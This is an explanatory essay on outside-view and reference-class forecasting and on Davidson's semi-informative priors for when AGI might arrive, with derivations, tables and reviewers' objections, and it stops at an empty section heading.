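# The Outside View on Technology Forecasting, and Whether Deep Learning Is an Exception to It

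## What is the outside view, and how does it differ from a forecast built on details?

The outside view is a way of forecasting that starts from the statistics of similar past cases and sets aside the details of the present one. The inside view works from those details, such as the steps that remain and how long each will take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew the distinction in the 1970s to explain why people underestimate how long their projects will take, and governments have since used the outside view to budget for roads and railways. Forecasters have also applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Tom Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, written for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

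The two views often lead to different forecasts for AGI. Technologies that transform work and society have been rare, so the outside view usually gives AGI a low probability in any given decade. People who expect AGI soon tend to argue from the details, especially the progress of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data and has been the dominant approach in AI since about 2012. Whether that progress justifies discounting the historical record depends partly on how the outside view got its reputation and whether that reputation applies to a technology nobody has built.

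### Kahneman's curriculum project

In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. It included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education and an expert on curricula. After about a year of Friday meetings they had an outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he then asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

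He then asked Fox how much longer other teams that developed a curriculum from scratch had needed after reaching the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. Fox ranked Kahneman's team slightly below average. The group debated this for a few minutes and carried on as before. The team finished the book eight years later, by which time the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used it.

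Fox had known all of this when he wrote down his own guess, but he had not connected it with the forecast for his own team, and his guess fell within the same narrow range as everyone else's. The team had extrapolated from the two chapters they had written, which were easier than the later ones, and they had no way to foresee the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that would delay the work. Forecasters would call the other curriculum teams the reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the present one. Fox's 40 percent was a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in that class.

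One project proves little, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures in this case "surely a fluke". He argues only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and that it may show an inside-view forecast to be far from it.

The definition that later writers quote comes from Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). A forecaster taking the outside view looks at "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects", ignoring the details of the case at hand and without trying to predict how the project will unfold. The idea appeared before the name, in Kahneman and Tversky's report *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, republished in 1979), which separated singular information, about the case itself, from distributional information, about the outcomes of similar cases. For a new novel, the plot and the author are singular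 information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional.

They also explained why forecasts from singular information tend to underestimate how long things take. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but many are possible. If ten independent mishaps each have a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 65 percent. People do not intuitively grasp how these chances combine. When they add slack to a schedule, they usually add too little because their first estimate anchors the revised one.

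### From a reference class to a forecast

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Bent Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) describes the version that he and the consultancy Cowi developed for the British Department for Transport.

The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough to yield meaningful statistics and narrow enough that its members resemble the new project. For roads, Flyvbjerg used 172 completed projects. The forecaster next obtains the distribution of outcomes in the class. Of the road projects, 40 percent overran their budgets by at most 10 percent, and 80 percent overran by at most 32 percent. The forecaster then places the new project in that distribution, without having to predict what in particular will go wrong. If planners estimate that a motorway will cost £100 million, a client who accepts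 a 50 percent chance of an overrun adds 15 percent and budgets £115 million, while one who wants the risk below 20 percent budgets £132 million.

The last step is to adjust for whatever sets the project apart. Flyvbjerg lets managers use a smaller uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did on the projects in the class. The first practical test came in October 2004 with Line 2 of the Edinburgh tram. Its promoter had added 25 percent for contingency and optimism to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. The consultants Ove Arup instead applied the uplifts for rail, which gave £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. They also considered whether a smaller uplift was justified for the line, and found the justification weak. *Report for the Edinburgh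 Tram Inquiry* (2018) states the general standard that an unbiased inside view should either match the outside view or come with clear evidence of why the risks differ.

Kahneman and Tversky had proposed a rule for how far the details should move a forecast. Suppose an editor's instinct is that a book will sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The editor believes that, given two manuscripts, he would pick the better seller 80 percent of the time. Guessing would get him 50 percent, so they rescale his skill to run from zero (pure chance) to one (perfect foresight): 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The forecast then moves 60 percent of the way from the average to his instinct:

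4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

An editor with no skill should forecast 4,000 for every book, however much he loves one of them.

They acknowledged that forecasts of this kind will almost never predict an outcome beyond anything seen before, and that an expert could object to this. They answered that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones. That is a good answer for a publisher, who brings out many books and cares about the average error, but it is less reassuring to someone who must forecast a single event and would suffer greatly from missing it.

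Infrastructure suits the outside view unusually well because there are many comparable projects, their final costs are on record, and their cost forecasts are known to tend to be too low. Costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7 percent for rail, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 percent for roads, and Flyvbjerg found no improvement over 70 years. If poor data or crude models were to blame, he argues, the errors would scatter around zero and shrink as methods improved. He attributes them to optimism and to promoters who deliberately understate costs to win approval. A forecaster who uses past outcomes corrects for both without having to work out how much each contributed.

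The same correction works on a much smaller scale. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recounts a study by Buehler and colleagues in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When the researchers asked about similar work in the past, the students said they had finished it one day before the deadline.

### What changes for AGI

Nobody has built AGI, so we can't calculate a typical duration from finished AGI projects. Flyvbjerg, who advocates the outside view, concedes that it may miss outcomes that lie outside all precedent, and that the right class is harder to find for "new and unfamiliar technologies". He recommends the method most strongly for projects that are new to a particular town or firm but use technology that others know well. Kahneman and Tversky, who also advocated the method, called some forecasting problems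 "essentially unique" because little or no distributional information exists. One of their two examples was the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. They wrote that experts must rely on singular information alone for such questions. The arrival date of AGI looks like the same kind of question.

They did suggest one way around the problem, which is to compare a different quantity. Even if the costs of developing two unrelated products can't be compared, the percentages by which the projects exceed their budgets can be. Fusion engineers now do something similar. No fleet of fusion power plants exists, so leading institutions correct their cost estimates with overrun statistics from other large projects and accept that the pattern may not carry over, as *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes. But a fusion plant at least has a design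 and a budget. AGI has no agreed plan, and the forecaster wants to know when, or whether, it will arrive.

Davidson uses the outside view more loosely. He imagines someone who went into isolation when AI research began, around the Dartmouth conference of 1956, and who has since received only yearly reports on the number of researchers, the amount of computation and the fact that AGI does not exist yet. He then asks what probability this person should give to AGI by a certain year. The answer is a prior, meaning a probability held before considering certain evidence, in this case how capable AI systems have become and how fast they are improving.

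Base rates can supply a prior, but the two are different. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that distributional data are a kind of data, whereas a prior is defined by the order in which information comes in. A prior can be based on data from 172 road projects or on a hunch. Davidson bases his on several reference classes and acknowledges how much judgment that involves. He says that AGI has no clear historical analogies, and that he slightly extends Kahneman's term by giving weight to looser comparisons. He treats the result as a starting point that inside-view evidence can raise or lower.

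The difficulty has therefore moved to the first step, choosing a reference class. Hardly anyone disputes that a motorway belongs with other roads, but people do dispute which class AGI belongs in, and that choice can affect the forecast more than any calculation that follows. Forecasters also lack a known bias to correct for. Flyvbjerg could measure how far rail planners err because the railways eventually opened, but no AGI project has been completed, so nobody's optimism or pessimism about AGI can be measured in the same way.

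### The quarrel over the term

Some people instead see the lack of precedents as a reason to use the outside view. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021) opens with an anonymous remark that no one has ever seen an AGI takeoff (the period of rapid change that AGI might set off), so any attempt to understand one must use the outside view. Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI, calls this exactly backwards, because the outside view would be far more useful if there had already been many takeoffs.

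Kokotajlo thought the confusion arose because people had come to use the term for much more than its original meaning. From memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed what people called the outside view. The list included reference class forecasting, extending a trend in world economic output, deferring to expert surveys or markets, and adjusting an estimate by intuition to offset a suspected bias. Some people used the term for distrust of claims that sound like science fiction, and others for an intuition presented as a prior. He listed Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AGI timelines under both the outside and the inside view. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class.

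Kokotajlo offers that figure as an impression, but his main complaint holds whatever the true share is. The evidence for the outside view concerns reference classes, and applying the term to other methods makes them seem to have the same support. Someone who says that AGI soon is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset or may just find the idea weird, and a listener cannot tell which. He proposed dropping both terms and naming the method actually in use.

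Two reviews published with the essay disagreed with it. One reviewer thought a permanent ban was too strong, since people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", and a listener can always ask what a speaker means. Kokotajlo found this milder advice sensible but stood by his own. The other reviewer liked the essay but kept using the terms, because the items on each list did seem to have something in common. In this reviewer's view, the "outside" methods rely on patterns and the general shape of things, while the "inside" methods rely on specific claims about what causes what. On this reading, the labels describe how an argument works, not whether it is good.

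This wider distinction is useful for sorting arguments about AGI, but the track record of reference classes on roads and student essays doesn't extend to every pattern. The narrow sense is also still in use. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing AI forecasters, includes an instruction to start with the outside view by finding the base rate in the relevant reference class before turning to specifics.

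Trend extrapolation is hard to classify as an outside or inside view. A forecaster who extends a curve of AI performance is relying on a pattern, but there are many curves to choose from, and they give different dates. Any reason for trusting one over the others is a claim about what drives AI progress. Kokotajlo therefore put extrapolation alone on his outside list, and extrapolation backed by an argument for that particular trend on his inside list.

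## How can a technology that has never existed be given a probability?

Davidson's isolated forecaster can't get a usable probability by counting past successes. There were none in the 64 years to 2020, which gives a frequency of zero, and the same method would have ruled out the aeroplane in 1902. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the full version of his report, Davidson (2021) starts instead from a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the opposite case, in which an event has happened every time so far.

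### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, and asked how probable a sunrise is tomorrow. He treated each day as a trial with the same chance of success, p. The observer doesn't know p, so starts by giving equal weight to every value between 0 and 1. After each day, the observer shifts weight towards the values of p that made that day's outcome likely.

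For AGI the trials are years, and all of them have failed. If the chance of success is p, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N, so after N failures the weight on each value of p is proportional to that expression. The probability that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under these weights. With both integrals running from 0 to 1, it is:

∫ p(1 − p)^N dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)) ÷ 1/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 2).

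The forecaster would get the same answer by pretending to have seen one success and one failure before the trials began, then dividing the one success by N + 2 observations. (One formula in Davidson's summary misprints the denominator as trials + 1, but his worked figures use the correct + 2.) Counting from 1957, 64 years had passed without AGI by the end of 2020. The rule gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in 2021, a 1 in 67 chance in 2022 if it doesn't arrive in 2021, and so on.

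Those numbers look reasonable, but the rule gives absurd ones for the start of the period. Before any trials N is zero, and the chance of success in the first year is 1/2. The chance of success within ten years is

1 − (1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11) = 10/11, or 91%.

So the scientists who met at Dartmouth should have thought AGI as likely as not within a year and nearly certain within a decade. But people in 1956 already knew that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The early figures also depend on the forecaster's arbitrary choice of trial length. The chance of success within ten years rises to 99 percent with one-month trials and falls to 83 percent with two-year trials.

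### Putting back what people knew in 1956

Davidson traces both faults to Laplace's assumption of total ignorance. His remedy is to replace the 2 in the formula with a number m that the forecaster chooses. The probability that the next trial succeeds, after N failures, becomes

1/(N + m).

Before any trials, this equals 1/m, the first-trial probability. A large m means the forecaster expected AGI to be hard before anyone had tried. Such a forecaster starts with most of the weight on small values of p, rather than equal weight on every value as in the derivation above.

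To get the chance of success within n further trials, start from the chance that all of them fail. The next trial fails with probability (N + m − 1)/(N + m), the one after it with probability (N + m)/(N + m + 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied, each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (N + m − 1)/(N + m + n − 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (N + m − 1)/(N + m + n − 1) = n/(N + m + n − 1).

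Davidson asked about the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, so N is 64 and n is 16. The probability is 16/81, about 20 percent, with Laplace's m of 2, and 16/179, about 9 percent, with m at 100. If 2026 also ends without AGI, the same formula can be used with N at 70 and n at 10.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, if none by end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, if none by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
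| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The last column is calculated from the formula and does not come from Davidson. The probability in every row falls by three-eighths, because the numerator drops from 16 to 10 while the denominator stays the same. The denominator is unchanged because the target year hasn't moved, so N and n add up to 80 in both columns. Nearly all of the fall comes from having fewer years left. The six extra failures hardly affect the chance for any one year, which goes from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370 when m is 300.

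The formula also gives m a more natural meaning, because the chance of success reaches one half when n equals m − 1. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is therefore equivalent to a 1956 forecast that AGI had even odds of arriving within 299 years. It also implies a 14 percent chance within 50 years and 25 percent within 100. A forecaster can start from such a judgment and calculate m from it. This removes the problem with dividing time into trials, because someone who switches from years to months chooses a smaller first-trial probability and the forecast stays the same.

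Davidson favours first-trial probabilities between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He draws them from four reference classes, including ambitious research goals and transformative technologies, and warns that other people could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to his work from Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, mistakenly gives his first-trial probability as 4 percent. That figure is his year-based probability of AGI by 2036, and it is more than ten times his central value for a first trial.

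### Why decades of failure lower the odds so little

Researchers have promised AGI for two generations and failed, which people often take to mean that it can't be close. How much these failures should lower an estimate of its chances depends on how high the estimate started. The hazard rate, meaning the chance of AGI in the next year given that it has not arrived yet, is 1/(N + m), where 1/N is the starting estimate and m is the number of failures so far. After 64 failures, a starting estimate of 1/2 falls by 97 percent, to 1/66, while one of 1/300 falls by only 18 percent, to 1/364.

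The second forecaster changes so little because they largely expected the failures. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take centuries already put the chance of no AGI by 2020 at 82 percent. Laplace's forecaster put it at less than 2 percent, and so has to revise much more. When the 64 failures are counted, the probability of AGI within 16 years falls from 5.1 to 4.2 percent for the second forecaster and from 94 to 20 percent for Laplace's.

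Davidson concludes that the record of failure rules out high confidence in AGI by 2036 but can't justify a probability much below 5 percent. Anyone who says 1 percent must be relying on either a belief that AGI was always going to take many centuries or evidence about present AI systems. This seems right, and it limits what a sceptic can conclude from the field's long history, though the sceptic can still argue for a very large m.

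How much failures count also depends on how confident the forecaster was in the original estimate. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it will both give heads a probability of one half. After ten tails in a row, only the first will still say one half. Davidson represents this confidence with another input, v, the number of "virtual successes" that the forecaster pretends to have seen beforehand. The hazard rate becomes 1/(m + N/v). Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 trials then fail. With one virtual success, the hazard rate halves to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, and with a tenth of one, it falls to 1/1,100. Davidson finds the last two changes unreasonable and uses values of v between 0.5 and 1. The choice matters little when m is large. Lowering v from 1 to 0.5, for example, reduces his central estimate from 4.2 percent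 to 3.6 percent.

### When to start counting

The count of failures depends on when serious attempts began. Davidson mostly uses 1956, but one could also start in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to the brain's. Starting in 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9 to 12 percent when m is 100, because earlier failures no longer count, but it makes no visible difference when m is 1000.

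One could also start counting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate their work since the first societies. Counting every year since then as a full trial would reduce the probability to about 0.2 percent. Davidson objects that there was far less technological progress in a Bronze Age year than in a year today, so it should count for less. He weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, and finds that the seven thousand years before 1956 amount to 139 to 220 modern ones. With m at 100, this gives 4 to 5 percent. N and m enter the formula only as a sum, so adding 139 old failures has the same effect as starting in 1956 with m at 239.

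### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a poor choice of trial if the field is growing quickly, because far more work gets done in some years than in others. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation with two other kinds of trial.

In the first alternative, a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total number of years that people have spent on AI research. He uses percentages because he doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort required. If each researcher-year were a trial, exponential growth in the field would concentrate most of the probability in a period of about 20 years, and he doesn't know enough to justify that. He sets the percentage so that a field growing at about 4.3 percent a year, the rate for American research as a whole, gets one trial a year. AI publications had been growing by about 11 percent a year, which makes roughly two and a half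 trials a year. That gives 160 failures by 2020 and 40 more trials by 2036. With m at 300, the formula yields 40/499, or 8 percent, which is double the year-based estimate.

The other alternative counts training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A trial is a percentage increase in the compute used to train the largest system so far, so Davidson has to decide how much compute is equivalent to a given amount of research. He uses a finding by the AI company OpenAI that, over seven years, researchers had cut the compute needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44, which is equivalent to about five and a half doublings of compute. He estimates that the total number of researcher-years roughly doubled in that time. He therefore treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute, which gives a probability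 of around 10 percent for AGI by 2036.

Davidson also bases some estimates on biology. In one version, he assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a single system uses as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 30 years, about 10^24 operations. In another, he assumes an even chance by the time a system uses as much as evolution needed to produce the brain, about 10^41. Averaging several approaches of this kind gives 15 percent. He admits that the biological versions depart somewhat from the spirit of the exercise. They rely on claims about what intelligence requires, which his isolated forecaster was not supposed to use. The compute estimates also depend on a forecast of spending. In his moderate case, the largest training run costs $1 billion by 2036 and the price of computation falls a hundredfold.

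### Combining the models

These choices produce many models, and a forecaster may find several plausible. Davidson gives each an initial weight, then adjusts the weights according to how likely each model made it that there would be no AGI by 2020. Suppose someone gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. The first made 64 failures 12 percent likely, the second 61 percent and the third 94 percent. After the adjustment, the weights are 7, 36 and 56 percent, and the combined chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4 percent. Leaving the weights equal would have given 9.5 percent.

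The same method allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Failure is certain if AGI is impossible, so each year without AGI makes impossibility more probable, though the increase is slow. Someone who starts with a 20 percent probability that AGI is impossible, and puts the other 80 percent on a model with a first-trial probability of 1/300, reaches only 23 percent by 2020.

Davidson's published results combine all of this.

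| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on calendar-year trials | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher trials | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on compute trials | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Probability of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

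He set the weights by intuition. The high case also gives most of its weight to models that start counting around 2000 or later. According to Epoch AI, the central forecast reaches 10 percent around 2044 and doesn't reach 50 percent until after 2100.

The often-repeated 8 percent figure is based only on AGI not having arrived by the end of 2020. Davidson also calculated that the central figure drops to 4.6 percent if there is still no AGI by the end of 2025. Someone who accepts his inputs and agrees that no system had met his definition by then should quote the lower number.

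### Lindy's law

Under Laplace's rule, with m at 2, the chance that the wait ends within n more trials after N failures is n/(N + n + 1). This equals one half when n is N + 1. With one trial per year, something that has lasted N years therefore has an even chance of lasting about N more, which is Lindy's law. The "expected" remaining life in this law has to mean the median, because the chance of lasting at least n more years shrinks so slowly as n grows that the mean is infinite.

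Davidson distrusts the reasoning behind Lindy's law, though he doesn't use the name. Someone who concluded that a month-old building will probably stand for about another month would be wrong, as the history of other buildings shows. With a first-trial probability of 1/m, the median remaining life is N + m − 1, and Lindy's law leaves out the m − 1. If buildings typically stand for 600 months, a forecaster should expect about 601 more from the new one. The law is a good approximation only when N is much larger than m, because when something has far outlasted expectations, there is little evidence to go on besides its age. The same limit applies when forecasters use the law on trends.

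The law is usually associated with things that last, but it is more optimistic about AGI than that might suggest. Seventy years without AGI would imply an even chance that it arrives within the next 71, by 2097. Davidson's central first-trial probability, with calendar years as trials, implies a median wait of 369 more years, much longer than the 70 so far.

### Objections

Research isn't like tossing a coin repeatedly, because each year's work builds on the last. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, yet the formula gives that year the highest probability. Davidson discusses this problem at length in his reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report together.

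His main answer is a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, each with its own unknown difficulty. The yearly chance of AGI is then close to zero at first, rises for some decades and slowly declines. He sets this model to give the same chance of AGI within 100 years as the simple one, and after about 50 years their hazard rates are within a factor of two of each other. A related model, in which the tasks can be completed in any order, raises his estimate from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two tasks and 6.9 percent with a hundred, because it moves probability from the early years to later ones.

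The agreement depends on not knowing how many steps remain. As far as the forecaster in the model knows, there may be only one. Davidson also considers a case in which three independent tasks are known to be unfinished, each with Laplace's generous odds. The chance of completing all three by 2036 is then 0.8 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single task. That chance would be the same if researchers had already completed 997 other tasks, because the model does not treat the ease of earlier tasks as evidence that the remaining ones are easy. Davidson's isolated forecaster has no view on how many steps are left. Researchers who think that AGI needs three more breakthroughs, or only larger models, do have a view, so the sequential model gives them no reason to accept 8 percent.

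Other critics reject the idea of a first trial. A commenter on the copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the forum LessWrong argued that there is no clear-cut first trial, that any such trial would have no sensible probability, and that it would reveal nothing about later trials. The commenter called the resulting prior "useless". This complaint is partly about wording, because 1/300 is another way of stating a 25 percent chance within a century of effort, so a forecaster never has to picture the first trial. Davidson also argues that one can drop the trials and treat the formula as a direct description of how much effort AGI might take. He expects other reasonable curves based on the same judgments to change the answer by less than a factor of two, though he concedes that his argument for this is inconclusive. The complaint still applies to the choice of 25 percent,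 which can't be justified by the mathematics.

Hájek and Strasser also connected the choice of reference class with the number of virtual successes. If AGI clearly belongs to one class whose members are all about equally hard, the forecaster can be confident about its difficulty and should react slowly to failure. If it is loosely related to several classes that differ widely in difficulty, the forecaster should react faster. This supports using a low number of virtual successes for AGI, which has no obvious reference class.

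The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the economist Robin Hanson also reviewed the report. Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) begins by saying that a reader who trusts the algebra in a good mathematical paper can learn its assumptions and conclusions from the introduction, while in other papers the reader has to search for assumptions scattered throughout. This matters here because the forecast depends so heavily on its inputs that a reader who has checked every line of the derivation still has almost no forecast until they have judged the first-trial probability. Changing that probability from 1/50 to 1/3000 lowers the year-based chance of AGI by 2036 from 12 percent to 0.5 percent.

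A reader could also fairly ask whether the method would give decent odds to the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would differ, because no serious scientific field is trying to make one, the failures go back much further, and it is much more likely to be impossible. That is a reasonable answer, but choosing the inputs again depends on judgment. He grants that his judgments are too coarse to reflect small changes in the definition of AGI, which is awkward when people disagree about what would count.

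The method also has no track record. Davidson lists as future work a test that would apply it to the technologies people in 1920 expected to matter and check whether its probabilities were about right. Until someone does this, the outside view's success with roads and railways is weak evidence that his formula is accurate.

The prior's largest omission is the state of AI itself, which Davidson left out deliberately, though he acknowledges that it is the most important evidence for some people. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time were far from AGI. He also says a prior of this kind isn't worth calculating in some cases, such as the release of the next iPhone if Apple has announced the date, or the number of transistors on a chip if the count has risen steadily for decades.

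The formula also can't accommodate a belief that AGI will almost certainly arrive by some point. Suppose someone is sure that AGI needs at least 10^20 operations of training compute and is 90 percent confident that 10^40 would be enough. If each tenfold increase counts as a trial, fitting the formula to these beliefs gives a better than even chance of AGI by 10^23 operations. The formula always leaves some probability for very late arrivals, and it can limit that to 10 percent only by putting most of the rest near the start. For beliefs like these, Davidson recommends spreading the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between the two limits.

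## Which past cases should AGI be compared with?

Davidson takes his first-trial probability from past cases, and counting can't settle which cases are similar to AGI.

### One event, many classes

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). A doctor must decide whether to send John Smith, an Englishman with consumption. Smith belongs to both groups, and the two statistics support opposite decisions. Figures for English people with consumption would help if the doctor had them, but those people differ in age, diet and family history, and a class narrow enough to match Smith in every respect would contain only him.

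This is the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), says it arises when an event can be classified in various ways and its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers usually raise it against frequentism, which defines a probability as a frequency within a class. Hájek argues that versions of the other main interpretations of probability face it too, including subjectivism, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. Davidson therefore can't escape the problem by calling his first-trial probability a degree of belief. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. Smith then has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has consumption, and the two don't conflict. Hájek concedes that the doctor still has to decide which one to act on.

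The reference class problem is less severe for someone who makes many predictions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can then reduce it efficiently, though they can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with thousands of customers can check whether its forecasts were right on average for smokers, for drivers and for people over fifty. A forecast of AGI's first arrival can't be checked this way, because it concerns a single event that may never happen.

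The Moon landing shows how much the choice of reference class can matter. Davidson includes it among the successes of modern science, because nobody had managed sustained heavier-than-air flight before 1900 and people walked on the Moon in 1969. His reviewers suggested another class, "crazy-hard ancient ambitions", which includes flying to the Moon along with immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying and turning lead into gold cheaply. The Moon landing took about 70 years if it belongs to the first class and thousands if it belongs to the second, where it is the only ambition on the list achieved so far. AGI could plausibly go in either class, because it has been the aim of a research field since 1956 and people told stories about artificial minds long before that.

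### Davidson's four classes

Davidson chose his four classes because he could derive a somewhat meaningful limit or estimate from each, and he says they aren't necessarily the most relevant. He tried to include some that suggest high probabilities and some that suggest low ones. The figures below treat each calendar year since 1956 as a trial and assume no AGI by the end of 2020.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Weight |
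|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a scientific field | at least 1/1000 | at least 1% | at least 7% | Most |
| Transformative technologies | at most 1/100 | at most 9% | at most 33% | Some |
| Other technologies now being pursued | at most 1/100 | at most 9% | at most 33% | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6% | 25% | Least |

The first class contains ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. AGI fits because it has been a central aim of AI research from the beginning, well-funded organisations are pursuing it, and most relevant experts think it is possible. Other fields have met goals of this kind within decades. In 1927 nobody knew that DNA carried genetic information, and by 1957 biologists understood how DNA, RNA and proteins are related. Physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, and by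 1945 they had built an atomic bomb.

Given this record, Davidson favours a chance of at least 5 percent that AGI would arrive in the first 50 years of effort. Under his formula, a 5 percent chance corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/951, which he rounds to 1/1000.

The 5 percent is a judgment, and the record would support other figures. Davidson's full report lists 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years. If 75 years were also the median for AGI, the first-trial probability would be 1/76 and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 10 percent. But a list of successes leaves out the goals that fields never reached, and Davidson tries to allow for this. He offers a floor of 1/3000 for the first-trial probability, a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50, so two people who agree on this reference class can still disagree by a factor of more than 20 about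 the chance of AGI by 2036.

AGI would automate nearly all cognitive work, so it may also belong with technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson counts two of these in the last 10,000 years: the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. That is one every 5,000 years, which suggests a first-trial probability of 1/5000. AGI would then have a 0.3 percent chance of being developed by 2036.

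He gets a much higher figure by assuming that the chance of a transformation in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. A transformation is twice as likely in a year when technology improves by 2 percent as in a year when it improves by 1 percent. Progress is far faster now than it was in antiquity, so a transformation is much more likely in a recent year than in an ancient one. For 1957 he estimates a chance between 1/40 and 1/130, depending on how much total progress he assumes over human history. With n past transformations instead of two, the range is n/80 to n/260.

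This adjustment multiplies the yearly chance by between 38 and 125, so it matters far more than whether someone counts one transformation or three. The assumption behind it is sensible, because there are few opportunities for a breakthrough in a century when little changes, but two events are too few to test it. The estimate is only a ceiling for AGI, since some other technology could bring about the next transformation. Davidson finds the class useful because people often dismiss AGI by arguing that its effects would be unrealistically large. The rarity of such effects does count against AGI, but it is consistent with a probability as high as 9 percent by 2036. If AGI would change more than farming or industry did, though, the class may contain no comparable cases.

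Davidson's summary gives the ceiling for 2100 as 35 percent in the text but 33 percent in the table. The full report supports 33 percent for a first-trial probability of 1/100, as does the formula, 80/(64 + 100 + 79) = 33 percent. The 35 percent figure matches the top of his final range, which also accounts for growth in research and computing power.

The third class is a check on the first. If we give AGI a fair chance because a scientific field is working on it, we should do the same for other technologies that fields are working on. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* suggested mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead, and medicine that extends life faster than people age as examples. Davidson supposes that fields were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020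 and expects fewer than half of one to arrive in a decade, which allows each about 5 percent per decade. A first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 5.8 percent for the next decade after 64 failures, so he uses it as a rough ceiling. If he expects less than a quarter of one, the ceiling falls to 1/300, which is also his central estimate for AGI. He puts very little trust in these numbers, since they depend on how many projects count as transformative and on a guess about how many will succeed.

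The last class, notable mathematical conjectures, has the best data. The research group AI Impacts studied how long these conjectures take to resolve and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. AGI might resemble a conjecture if it needs one deep insight, but Davidson doubts that the two are alike. He gets his 6 percent by treating 1/170 as the chance in AGI's first year and lowering it after each year of failure. If the chance instead stayed at 1/170 every year, AGI would have a 9 percent chance of being developed by 2036.

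Davidson combines the classes by judgment to get his range for the first-trial probability. He calls all four arguments fairly weak. Much of the result comes from the 5 percent floor and the two ceilings, which all rely on his intuition, while the class with the best data gets the least weight. The exercise still narrows the range somewhat and lets critics see which judgment to dispute.

### Growth modes, ordinary technologies and new species

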